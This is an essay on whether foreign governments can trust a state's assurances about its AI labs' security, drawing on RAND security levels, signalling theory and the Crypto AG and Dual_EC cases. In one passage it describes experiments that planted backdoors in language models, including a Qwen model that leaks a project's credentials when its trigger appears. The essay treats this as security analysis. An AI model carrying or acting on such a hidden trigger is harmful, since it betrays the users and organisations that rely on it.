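# Can a Government's Assurances About Its Own AI Labs' Security Be Believed Abroad?

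## What a government's assurance about AI lab security says, and to whom

A government's assurance about an AI laboratory is a statement, meant for others to rely on, that the laboratory meets some level of security. It usually comes from the home state, the government with jurisdiction over the laboratory, which is well placed to know the facts. But that government also has reasons to present them favorably, since it may treat the company as a strategic asset and may want its models for military and intelligence work. Foreign governments, and the foreign firms and citizens who use the models, have to decide how much to trust the assurance. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, but the same question arises about China and any other state whose companies build frontier models, the most capable of their day.

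In the autumn of 2026 Washington came close to giving an assurance of this kind. The Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until US authorities had deemed them secure, according to the Bloomberg text in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Releasing a model on those terms would imply that American officials had examined it and found it secure. To weigh that assurance, an official in London or Beijing would need to know what the Americans had examined (the model's behaviour or the company's defences), which attackers they had considered, whether they had ever rejected a model, and whether any American agency kept a copy for its own use. The British government preferred to examine models itself, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a state body that tests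 frontier models, would be able to evaluate them before release. He added that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Model weights and the five security levels

Most discussion of laboratory security concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which encode what it can do. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why they are worth stealing. Training is expensive, and RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computing power, which RAND puts at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief can then run the model without the developer's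 restrictions or monitoring.

Theft of this kind can also go unnoticed because, as SecurityWeek pointed out, an intruder can copy the weights without altering the original. Interviewees from national security agencies told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. A government that cites a laboratory's clean record is therefore offering weak evidence that the laboratory is safe.

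RAND graded security by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
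| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

The gap between SL4 and SL5 matters most to other governments. The top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to withstand. They rarely mount the kind SL5 addresses, in which dedicated teams tailor their research to a single target. RAND listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, among them unpatched software, bribery, planted job candidates, compromised suppliers and military takeover, and defending against one does not protect against the others. RAND's SL4 benchmark already calls for isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and a ban on other devices near the machines. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn the level into requirements, says SL5 has to hold against attackers whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the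 art. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* includes cyber, physical, insider and supply-chain security in SL5. Commercial labs face a further difficulty because they cannot isolate a model that millions of outsiders are using.

Nobody outside the labs and their governments can say with confidence where the labs stand on this scale. In the talk *Security*, on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said before estimating their level that it was "not publicly stated anywhere". CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, asserted in a blog post that the Chinese Communist Party could steal the most advanced American models, and that even developing an option to secure some weights against states could take years. It published no tests to support this. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's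 lead author, Nevo, proposed a national effort to reach SL5, which implies that the labs have not reached it.

Even a perfectly honest certifier would struggle to judge which real systems meet RAND's security levels. RAND called this task "challenging and even controversial", and it did not offer its benchmarks as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts it consulted agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do, but much less about what states can do. An assurance at SL2 would therefore be easy to check, but foreign ministries would have little interest in it. They would all care about an assurance at SL5, which would rest on contested judgement. Neither assurance would cover a laboratory's know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats the methods behind the models as a separate problem, because they sit in code, documents and people's heads, and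 an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The laboratory is secure" can mean that outsiders cannot steal the weights, that nobody has tampered with the model, or that the home state has no undisclosed access to it. RAND's scale measures only protection against theft.

Tampering means altering a model so that it misbehaves, perhaps only when a particular trigger appears. RAND left tampering out of scope, and it calls for different evidence. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models using a public dataset and a rented processor. When the altered model met its trigger inside a coding tool, it handed over a project's credentials. In another experiment, Pillar Security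 and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. In guidance for companies, Microsoft and NVIDIA write, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". They recommend cryptographic signatures, which let users confirm that they received the file the developer published.

That remedy has limits for a foreign customer. Both experiments used open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter. Customers can reach a closed model only through an online service, so they have no file to compare, and a tamperer would have to get inside the company or already be there. A valid signature also does not show whether someone altered the model before the developer signed it.

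The claim about state access differs from the other two because a government may not need to break in to get a laboratory's weights. The laboratory may agree to share them, or the law may compel it to, so a laboratory that keeps out every foreign service could still give its own government a copy. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief, but its researchers warned that laboratories will find their weights much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic operations.

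A government that discloses some access to its labs' models can still truthfully claim that it has no secret access. Under Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed in June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the federal government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. People abroad can read the order, but they cannot see whether the government has any further access. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) lists the uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the difficulties of checking any AI agreement. A claim to have no secret access is among the hardest negative claims to prove, because a single leaked document can refute it but no number of innocent documents can confirm it.

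Work that supports one of a government's claims can weaken another. CSET urged the US intelligence community, especially the National Security Agency (NSA), to explore how companies could reach the highest levels of security. The NSA is probably one of the few bodies that can help a company withstand attacks by a top-tier state. But it is also an intelligence agency, so the deeper its engineers work inside a lab's systems, the harder it is for foreigners to trust that the engineers are only defending those systems.

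### Who is listening

Allied governments depend on the technology, and criminals or hostile states could use a stolen model against them too. They have some leverage, since they can ask for briefings or, as Britain did, for tests of their own. Their exposure to the home state is less clear-cut, because an ally may object to secret access by Washington but still prefer it to theft by anyone else.

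Foreign customers and publics have other worries. A bank in Frankfurt loses a great deal if its supplier's model contains a backdoor, or if a foreign agency can read what its staff type into the service, but little directly if someone steals the model's weights. A promise about the weights alone would not protect customers' queries, which the weights do not record but the company's other systems may. Most members of the public will never see a technical assessment and will judge it by who vouches for it.

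Even a rival government that might steal from a laboratory itself has reasons to care about the laboratory's security. A terrorist group or a third state could steal a model from an American company and use it against China. If rivals agree to limit what their companies may develop or release, a leak would also give the restricted capability to someone who never signed the agreement. The rival also wants to know whether a civilian laboratory is a front for military use. Harack and colleagues plan for a world in which armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret purposes, and they argue that states may have to forgo agreements they would otherwise want if they have no way to check one another's compliance.

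Good security can make a rival more nervous about hidden military use. States already watch each other through what Harack and colleagues call unilateral verification, which includes satellite images and intelligence operations. A laboratory at SL5 would, by definition, keep out the spies who might have told Beijing what the Pentagon was doing there, so Beijing would have to rely more on the home state's word about access, or on inspection. But inspection is subject to what Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff, in which what a state reveals to prove its good conduct may leave it less secure. Inspectors shown a laboratory's defences, for example, would learn things useful to a thief.

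### Flattery and concealment

Flattery, the temptation to overstate a national champion's security, mainly affects the claims about theft and tampering. The American body best placed to give a technical verdict is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed CAISSI in 2026. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in a story that La Nación ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that its findings might be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and money. The account of the new reporting line rests on two anonymous former officials, and nobody has shown that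 a finding was changed. Even so, a foreign reader has less reason than before to treat the center's silence as good news.

The government has an incentive to flatter its labs, but it also wants to keep rivals from stealing their weights. Under the June order, protecting American intellectual property from adversaries is national policy. Officials therefore have good reason to find out privately how secure the labs are. They have much less reason to publish bad findings, partly out of loyalty to the company and partly because publicly admitting weakness would invite theft. Even an honest government would therefore tend to announce good results and withhold poor ones.

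Concealment, the temptation to hide the state's own access, bears on the third claim. The American arrangements of 2026 put intelligence officials close to the centre of policy. Under the June order, the director of the NSA decides, by a classified process, which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to fall within the scheme. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges by it, so no qualified outsider can catch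 errors. Liu's concern was domestic, but a foreign government must also worry that no outsider could catch a lie. None of this is evidence of secret access, but the officials who would know of any are obliged by their work to keep quiet about it.

The same two incentives exist in China. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, cites an analyst at the security firm TeamT5 who said Beijing increasingly views its companies' AI cyber capabilities as strategic assets. It also reports that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, so foreign users can't download and examine it as they could earlier versions and have to rely on what others say about it.

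### No public certificate so far

No government appears to have formally and publicly certified that an AI laboratory's weights are secure. News coverage up to 4 December 2026 contains no report of one doing so, but this is weak evidence because journalists could have missed a narrower approval under a general scheme such as FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, or a European, British or Chinese equivalent.

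Existing measures fall short in various ways. The classified process under the June order measures how well a model can attack computer systems, not how well its owner can defend it, and the order rules out reading its provisions as a mandatory licence. CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers likewise provide for testing models for national security risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. An Illinois statute comes closer in substance. From 1 January 2027 it will require large developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. But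 the statute only creates a duty and does not establish that any developer has met it.

Under an accord with the White House, the leading American companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The accord is not binding, and in November Clayton was still working with the signatories on common standards, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) outlines three possible schemes that go further: legal standards that the government would enforce with inspections and its own penetration tests, an authorisation for companies that sell to federal agencies, and an industry certificate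 with a public register. Mitch, Malone and colleagues expected only the first to set standards high enough to defend against other states, and it would need an act of Congress.

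## Theory: when an interested party's word carries information

A foreign ministry that hears Washington call a laboratory secure learns something only if Washington would have been less likely to say so about an insecure one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much the ministry should revise its belief. Suppose the ministry initially thinks the laboratory is as likely to be secure as not. It estimates that Washington would call the laboratory secure 95% of the time if it were, and 80% of the time if it were not, out of loyalty to a national champion. That 80% is Washington's false-assurance rate. Dividing 95 by 80 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.19, which is how many times more probable the assurance is if the laboratory is secure than if it is not. Multiplying the ministry's prior odds of 1 to 1 by that ratio raises its belief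 that the laboratory is secure from 50% to about 54%.

An adverse finding would change the ministry's belief far more than praise would. On the same figures, the home state would fault a secure laboratory 5% of the time and an insecure one 20% of the time, so a public finding of weakness cuts the ministry's belief that the laboratory is secure to 20%. The ministry expects praise seven times in eight, so the small rises after praise and the large fall after criticism balance on average. *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives the general rule that nobody should expect a piece of information, before receiving it, to shift an estimate up or down on average. An audience can reasonably think better of a laboratory after hearing praise only if it would have thought worse of it after hearing none.

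But a government with bad news may say nothing. If the ministry knows that the home state examined the laboratory, it can treat silence as a bad finding. If the home state examines only half its laboratories and does not say which, most silence concerns laboratories that were never examined, and a ministry that hears nothing should lower its estimate only to about 47%. A government that keeps its review schedule secret can therefore hide bad results with little harm to its champions.

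All these percentages are invented, and nobody has measured a real home state's false-assurance rate. But economists and political scientists have worked out which circumstances would raise or lower it.

### Cheap talk

An announcement affects the home state or anyone else only through how listeners respond. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982) set out the founding model in *Strategic Information Transmission*, in which an informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. They showed that in equilibrium, where neither party could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender divides the range of possible truths into bands and in effect reports only which band the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired errors in the proof and confirmed the theorem in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

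A vague message can be credible when a precise one would not be. Suppose a laboratory's security lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The foreign ministry wants to trust the laboratory exactly as much as it deserves. The home state always wants the ministry's trust to be 0.1 higher than that, but no more, since an ally that relied heavily on a poorly secured laboratory would blame the home state when the laboratory's security failed. The home state would inflate a precise report, and the ministry would discount it. But the home state can credibly report one of two grades, "weak" for security below 0.3 and "sound" for security above it. The ministry responds with the midpoint of each band, a trust of 0.15 or 0.65. If the laboratory's security is 0.25, the home state wants a trust of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it admits the weakness. If the laboratory's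 security is 0.35, the home state says "sound", and the ministry cannot tell that laboratory from the best in the world. If the home state wanted 0.25 more trust than the laboratory deserved, even a report limited to two grades would convey no information.

An interested party's word can carry information when its interests partly coincide with the listener's. Crawford and Sobel found that signals become more informative as the parties' preferences grow more alike. The American and British governments would both suffer if criminals stole a frontier model, so the British government should give some weight to an American statement about theft. The Chinese government should give it less, because the American government would like Chinese spies to think the defences are strong whether or not they are.

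A sender's word carries more information when the sender can withhold facts but not falsify them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models of this kind from cheap talk. Asseyer and Weksler, in a paper on certification, trace what they call "a powerful unraveling argument" to Viscusi, Grossman, Hart and Milgrom. The seller of the best product proves its quality. The seller of the next best then does the same to avoid being grouped with inferior ones, and so on until only the seller of the worst stays silent and buyers treat silence as an admission of low quality. If laboratories could prove their security this way, a government's silence would be strong evidence that its laboratories were insecure. But disclosure can itself weaken security, so the owner of a secure laboratory also has a reason to keep quiet, and the unravelling may never start.

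### Signals that cost something

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can try to make their word credible. They can sink costs, by paying up front for something like a troop mobilization, or tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they fail to follow through. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the second idea to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1950s. In Fearon's games, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war.

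A costly signal separates honest governments from bluffers only if bluffers find the cost harder to justify. A government that pays for guards and isolated storage makes a laboratory harder to rob, so the spending is evidence about theft even if nobody intended it as a signal. It is not evidence about the government's own access, because a state that had secretly copied the weights would pay for the same guards, if only to keep its copy exclusive.

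A government could tie its hands by accepting a penalty for false assurances, perhaps compensating foreign customers or letting allies suspend purchases. If it were tempted to vouch for a laboratory with weak security, it would weigh its gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure. If one false assurance in ten comes to light, the penalty has to exceed ten times the gain to deter it. In Fearon's account, leaders fear punishment by their own public. Voters may punish a president who backs down from a threat, but they have little reason to punish one who oversold an American company to foreigners, so the penalty would probably have to come from abroad.

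Fearon admitted it was a puzzle that the logic ruling out bluffing in his games does not seem to operate in every real case. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, suggested that the list of mechanisms was incomplete and added two. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs have already been paid, but the sender can recoup them by keeping its word. Hosting foreign inspectors year after year would be an installment cost, but the home state could stop paying it by sending the inspectors away. Quek notes this weakness in installment costs to which the sender is not irrevocably committed. A deposit that the home state got back after honouring inspection rights for several years would be a reducible cost.

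In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, tied hands and installments raised credibility only when the costs were high, whereas reducible costs raised it even when they were low. If the same pattern holds for assurances about companies, backing a code of conduct with a token fine would not make a government more credible abroad, but a modest deposit might.

CSET, which has applied costly signalling to AI, notes that private companies lead much of the work and that their incentives may diverge from those of their home state. A laboratory that stakes its own money on its security puts nothing of the government's at risk. International bodies can also be hard to classify. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats them as either commitments or costly signals. A government that joined an inspectorate it could leave at will would have made a rather weak commitment.

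### Biased advisers and neutral mediators

A biased source can still be informative. In Calvert's 1985 model of political advice, a rational decision maker should in some circumstances seek out advice slanted towards what she already favours, even if other advice is just as easy to get. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) applies this reasoning to foreign policy. When an adviser recommends against his known leanings, his advice is surprising, and so it alerts a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's opinion cannot. This works only if the listener knows which way the adviser leans and the adviser is sometimes willing to speak against his own side.

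The value of such advice depends on the decision. Suppose a ministry will let its agencies use an American model if it puts the chance of good security above 30%. Praise from Washington raises its estimate from 50% to 54%, which doesn't affect the decision, but an adverse finding lowers it to 20% and makes the ministry refuse. The home state's advice is therefore useful to this ministry, even though it flags only one insecure laboratory in five. The advice is of no use to a ministry that requires 80%, because that ministry would refuse after either praise or criticism.

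*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2002) suggests that a neutral party can be less credible than a somewhat biased one. In its model, one state must decide how much to demand of an opponent who may or may not be willing to fight, and a mediator has imperfect evidence about the opponent's willingness. In Kydd's illustration, the evidence is wrong 40% of the time, so it can move a 50% belief only to 60% or 40%. A mediator who wants only peace will always say that the opponent is willing to fight, because that leads to smaller demands and less risk of war. The state knows this and ignores her. To be credible, she must lean towards the state enough that she would willingly report that the opponent was unwilling to fight. If she leans too far, she will urge large demands whatever her evidence.

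Kydd's cases are the Falklands and Kosovo. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American Secretary of State, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's General Galtieri that Britain would fight for the islands. This was true, but Galtieri did not believe it, which Kydd attributes to Haig's sympathy for the British. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin, whose government leaned towards Serbia, persuaded Slobodan Milosevic to accept NATO's terms. The two cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since the long bombing campaign may also have persuaded Milosevic.

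An international agency that mainly wanted trade in AI to continue, or an arms agreement to survive, would resemble the mediator who wants only peace, because it would have a motive to certify laboratories whatever it found. A suspicious government has more reason to believe a reviewer who would have been pleased to find fault. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) reaches a similar result about a policy maker who needs parliament's consent. If she only wants to learn, she should pick an adviser who shares her views, but to persuade a sceptical parliament she should pick one whose views are closer to parliament's. To be believed abroad, a home state should therefore choose reviewers more suspicious than itself, and accept that some will refuse to certify its laboratories.

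Kydd thinks parties will accept a mediator biased against them when others would take a refusal as a sign of something to hide. This applies poorly to laboratory security, because a government can turn foreign reviewers away on grounds of secrecy and may well be sincere. Suitable reviewers are also scarce. Kydd observes that the people who know most about one side have often come to share its outlook, and British evaluators may know American laboratories well because of the same close ties that make Beijing discount their opinion. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult an aligned adviser whose information may be redundant, a more biased adviser who knows more, or both. Consulting both is not always best, because the leader may have to drop the aligned adviser to keep the better-informed one truthful. Adding friendly governments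 to a joint review would therefore not necessarily improve it.

Kydd does see a role for neutral experts when the parties share an uncertainty about the world and neither is hiding the answer. Whether a given storage system would withstand a leading intelligence service is partly such a question, since the laboratory and its government may not know either. A neutral engineering body could be credible on that point. But the government knows whether it has secretly obtained the weights, so Kydd's exception doesn't cover that question.

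### Certifiers who choose what to reveal

A certifier who never lies can still choose how much to disclose. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri 1999) models businesses that investigate a seller's quality and then decide what to tell buyers. In a class of such markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade. Sellers will pay for a pass because buyers would otherwise assume the worst. Competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

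Single-grade certificates are common. *Coarse Grades* notes that Underwriters Laboratory, the American product-safety certifier, typically keeps its exact test results confidential and lets firms display only a pass. The voluntary American Energy Star label for household goods shows only that a product has met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label for large appliances gives expected energy use and cost.

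Lizzeri's model depends on the certifier's control over the information, and a home state has a lot of control. It may be the only party with both access to the laboratory and classified knowledge of the attackers. Its motive would be prestige and exports, whereas Lizzeri's certifiers want fees, but saying only that a lab is "secure" would serve it just as well. Suppose a foreign reader considers each of RAND's five security levels equally likely. If the home state passes every lab at SL3 or above, a pass raises the chance that the lab is at SL5 from 20% to 33%. If the threshold is SL2, the chance is 25%, and if it is SL4, the chance is 50%. A reader who does not know the threshold cannot tell which figure applies, so publishing the standard would help considerably even if the test results stayed secret.

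A coarse certificate can still improve security at home. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier gives sellers more reason to supply quality, though less than they would have if buyers could observe quality themselves. A laboratory might therefore improve its defences to earn a pass, even if foreigners rightly regard that pass as vague.

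### What a second signature adds

Suppose a body outside the home state's government examines the laboratory for itself and also signs the assurance. It signs 95% of the time if the laboratory is secure and 20% of the time if it is not, so its signature has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, four times that of the home state's. After both signatures, the ministry is about 85% confident that the laboratory is secure. The outside body's signature alone would have brought that to 83%, so the home state's signature adds about two percentage points.

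The calculation multiplies the two ratios, which is valid only if the witnesses are independent. That is, for someone who already knows the laboratory's true condition, hearing one witness must not help predict what the other will say. Co-signers who sign whenever the home state does add nothing to its assurance, however many or eminent they are.

| What the ministry learns | Its belief that the laboratory is secure |
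|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| The home state reports a weakness | 20% |
| The home state says "secure" | 54% |
| The home state says "secure", and a co-signer who always follows it signs | 54% |
| The same, but the co-signer follows the home state half the time and otherwise uses its own evidence | 66% |
| The same, but the co-signer always uses its own evidence | 85% |
| The home state says "secure", and the independent co-signer publicly refuses | 7% |

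Reviewers will probably depend partly on the home state in most cases. They may read documents that it selected or run tests that its own agency designed, and then they will tend to miss what it missed. A co-signer who works from the home state's file therefore has the same credibility problem as the home state. Kydd makes the same point about mediators. If a mediator believes what a party tells her and passes it on, that party will bluff to her just as it would have bluffed to its opponent.

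A co-signer needs freedom to dissent in public, because its signature is informative only if it could have refused. In the last row, a refusal lowers confidence in the laboratory's security to 7%, and a home state that foresees such a fall will want a confidentiality clause. Suppose it gets one, quietly approaches three independent reviewers and publishes the name of one who agrees to sign. There is a 49% chance that at least one of the three will sign for an insecure laboratory. A ministry that knows about the arrangement should then raise its confidence only to 71%, while one that doesn't will wrongly raise it to 85%. Competition among certifiers can bring full disclosure in Lizzeri's model, but it can mislead when the party under review chooses which verdict to show. Announcing the reviewer before the review begins would prevent this.

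The co-signer also needs a reason to keep its false-assurance rate at 20%. An allied government whose own ministries use the model has one, because its mistakes harm it directly. An evaluator that depends on the laboratory for fees or future invitations may lose more by reporting an unwelcome truth than by making an error that nobody discovers. If it gives in to that pressure and signs for 80% of insecure laboratories, its assurance is no more informative than the home state's, whether or not it is independent.

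### When the certifier is the suspect

On theft, the home state is a biased source about someone else's defences, but on undisclosed state access it is describing its own conduct. A government that has secret access and wants to keep it must deny it or decline to comment, just as an innocent government would. If it issues a denial 95% of the time in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the ministry's estimate stays at 50%. The government's advantage depends on the audience's ignorance, so the two have no common interest that could make cheap talk informative.

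A second signature helps less here as well. The co-signer would depend on the suspected government for clearances and on the company for records, and the law might forbid the company to mention an order it had received. Suppose a reviewer would find a hidden channel one time in ten, and signs 95% of the time when there is no secret access and 90% of the time when there is. Its signature would raise the ministry's confidence that there is no secret access from 50% to only 51%. More reviewers would help little if they all failed for the same reason, such as an order that appears in no file they were allowed to see.

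Penalties face the same difficulty, because the state would have to investigate itself before anyone could collect. The company is no better placed to vouch, because it has a commercial reason to deny access and perhaps a legal duty to do so. Myers's reasoning about unexpected advice suggests that an admission from either would be highly informative, but foreigners can hardly count on getting one.

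### Belief, posture and reputation

In these models, audiences act on what they believe, but a government may gain by claiming not to believe an assurance. Beijing could privately accept that an American laboratory was secure and still denounce the assurance, to justify restrictions on American AI models or to extract inspection rights. Its purchases and precautions would be better evidence of what it believes than its statements.

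Audiences also start with different levels of confidence. An ally who starts at 80% reaches 96% after the home state and the independent co-signer have both signed. A rival who starts at 10% and accepts the same error rates reaches only 39%. Both have reasoned correctly. More independent evidence would close the gap between them, but rewording the assurance would not.

Foreign audiences may also assume different error rates. Some studies have found that negative information about a candidate strengthened voters' good opinion of him, and *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes scenarios in which this could happen in a model of rational decision making. An assurance could likewise backfire. Suppose a rival thinks Washington would call an insecure laboratory secure 95% of the time, to discourage thieves, but a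 secure one only 80% of the time. Hearing a laboratory called secure should then lower the rival's belief that it is secure from 50% to 46%. Only surveys and endorsement experiments can show how many people reason like this.

Concern for their reputation might keep certifiers honest over time, but Kydd, in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, found that a mediator's wish to be known as honest can overcome only a limited amount of bias. Reputation also works only if mistakes come to light. If a mediator persuades a state to lower its demands and peace holds, nobody learns whether the opponent would really have fought. Laboratory security has a similar problem, because theft can go unnoticed and a weak laboratory that nobody attacks looks like a strong one. Suppose a certifier reviews ten laboratories, half of them insecure, and one false assurance in ten becomes public. The flattering home state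 of the example would average 0.4 exposed errors, and a certifier that wrongly vouches for 20% of insecure laboratories would average 0.1. Most of the time neither would have any, so foreigners could not tell them apart by their records.

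## Disclosed records: governments' access to systems they presented as secure

A certifier's false assurances hurt its reputation only if somebody exposes them, as has eventually happened in encryption. Foreigners who use cipher machines and encryption standards, like those who use AI laboratories' products, depend on technology they cannot easily examine. An intelligence service with influence over the supplier has both the skill to strengthen that technology and a motive to weaken it. For a few cases, leaked papers and later inquiries now show who had access, who knew about it, and how little the officials responsible for checking had heard.

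### Crypto AG

The Swede Boris Hagelin founded Crypto AG in Switzerland in 1952 to make machines that encrypted diplomatic and military messages, according to Swissinfo's *No official outcry in Swiss Crypto spying affair*. American intelligence cooperated with its owner from the 1950s, and in 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. They rigged its machines to make the codes easy for them to break. TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm* lists some 120 countries as customers, including Iran, India and Pakistan, whose governments did not know who owned their supplier. The CIA continued the operation after the BND left in 1993. Crypto went into liquidation in 2018, and journalists exposed the scheme in February 2020.

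Crypto AG's customers thought they were buying from a private company in a neutral country. The Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services observed that any firm in Switzerland benefits from the country's neutral image, which gives foreign agencies a reason to use one as cover. The committee opened an inquiry in the same month as the press reports and published a 64-page report in November. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) translates the summary and some of the detail.

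The committee found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto and that the company exported machines with breakable encryption. The service kept this to itself and collected details of the weak algorithms and lists of customers so that it could read their messages too. It later secured lasting access to this knowledge with American consent. For that reason the committee held that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what the company did. One committee member, Philippe Bauer, nonetheless called the eavesdropping "a service to our country", and Swissinfo cites a hostage crisis in Libya as an example.

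Very few Swiss officials knew the secret. Within the intelligence service, only the successive heads and at most two other employees knew, and defence ministers did not learn of it until August 2019. In 1994 and 1995, after Iran had jailed the Crypto salesman Hans Bühler, the federal police investigated the company and tried to establish who owned it. The intelligence service knew but withheld the information, so the police had to close the case without an answer. The committee found no sign that the government had pressured the police, and it credited the justice minister with a real effort to clarify the ownership.

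A Swiss minister who told a worried customer in 1995 that the police had found nothing would therefore have been telling the truth. Cheap-talk models treat the home state as a single speaker who knows the facts, but in this case the people who could speak for the state did not know what others within it were keeping quiet. Foreigners who judge an assurance by the honesty of the minister who gives it can be badly misled. It matters more whether the intelligence service has itself endorsed the statement, and whether anyone could punish the service for lying.

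A review by friendly governments would not necessarily have helped either. The signals intelligence agencies of Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France had worked together since 1976 in an alliance called Maximator, and they exchanged the algorithms used in Crypto's weakened devices. If those five countries had jointly reviewed the company, their approval would have been little evidence that its devices were secure, because their agencies gained from the weakness and none of the governments wanted to find it.

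The Swiss could protect their own communications to some extent. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* accepts that Crypto never sold weak machines to Swiss agencies, and explains that Swiss officials could inspect the devices and even influence their design. They could do this only with suppliers who developed and built their products in Switzerland, and the report concludes that buying encryption from abroad was irresponsible. But a second Swiss manufacturer, which the Swiss broadcaster SRF named in November 2020 as Omnisec, did sell insecure equipment to the federal government. SRF reported that the buyers included the country's own secret services and the bank UBS. The Defence Department had discovered the problem sometime between 2002 and 2008 and quietly fixed it. Buying from a domestic supplier therefore did not guarantee security, though inspection gave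 the Swiss a chance to repair the damage that Crypto's foreign customers did not have.

### A standard with room for a trapdoor

In the second case, a government body publicly endorsed the product. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency where the Commerce Department later set up CAISI, publishes encryption standards that companies use worldwide. In 2006 it approved Dual_EC_DRBG, an NSA-designed method for generating random numbers. Computers derive secret encryption keys from such numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can break most of the encryption built on them.

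Dual_EC uses points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which one can multiply a point by a whole number. Multiplying is easy, but working out the number from the starting point and the result is practically impossible. The standard fixed two public points, P and Q. At each step the generator holds a secret number, s. It multiplies Q by s, takes one coordinate of the result (256 bits long in the common version), drops 16 bits and outputs the other 240. It then multiplies P by s and uses a coordinate of that result as the next secret number.

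Whoever chose the points P and Q could also know a number d for which P = dQ. An eavesdropper who knows d can take one block of output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. About half correspond to points on the curve, and one of those is sQ. Multiplying sQ by d gives sP, which yields the generator's next secret number. The eavesdropper can check the guesses against the next block of output, then compute everything the generator will produce. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, by a group of cryptographers, puts the output needed at 32 bytes. Nobody without d can do this, and users see nothing unusual.

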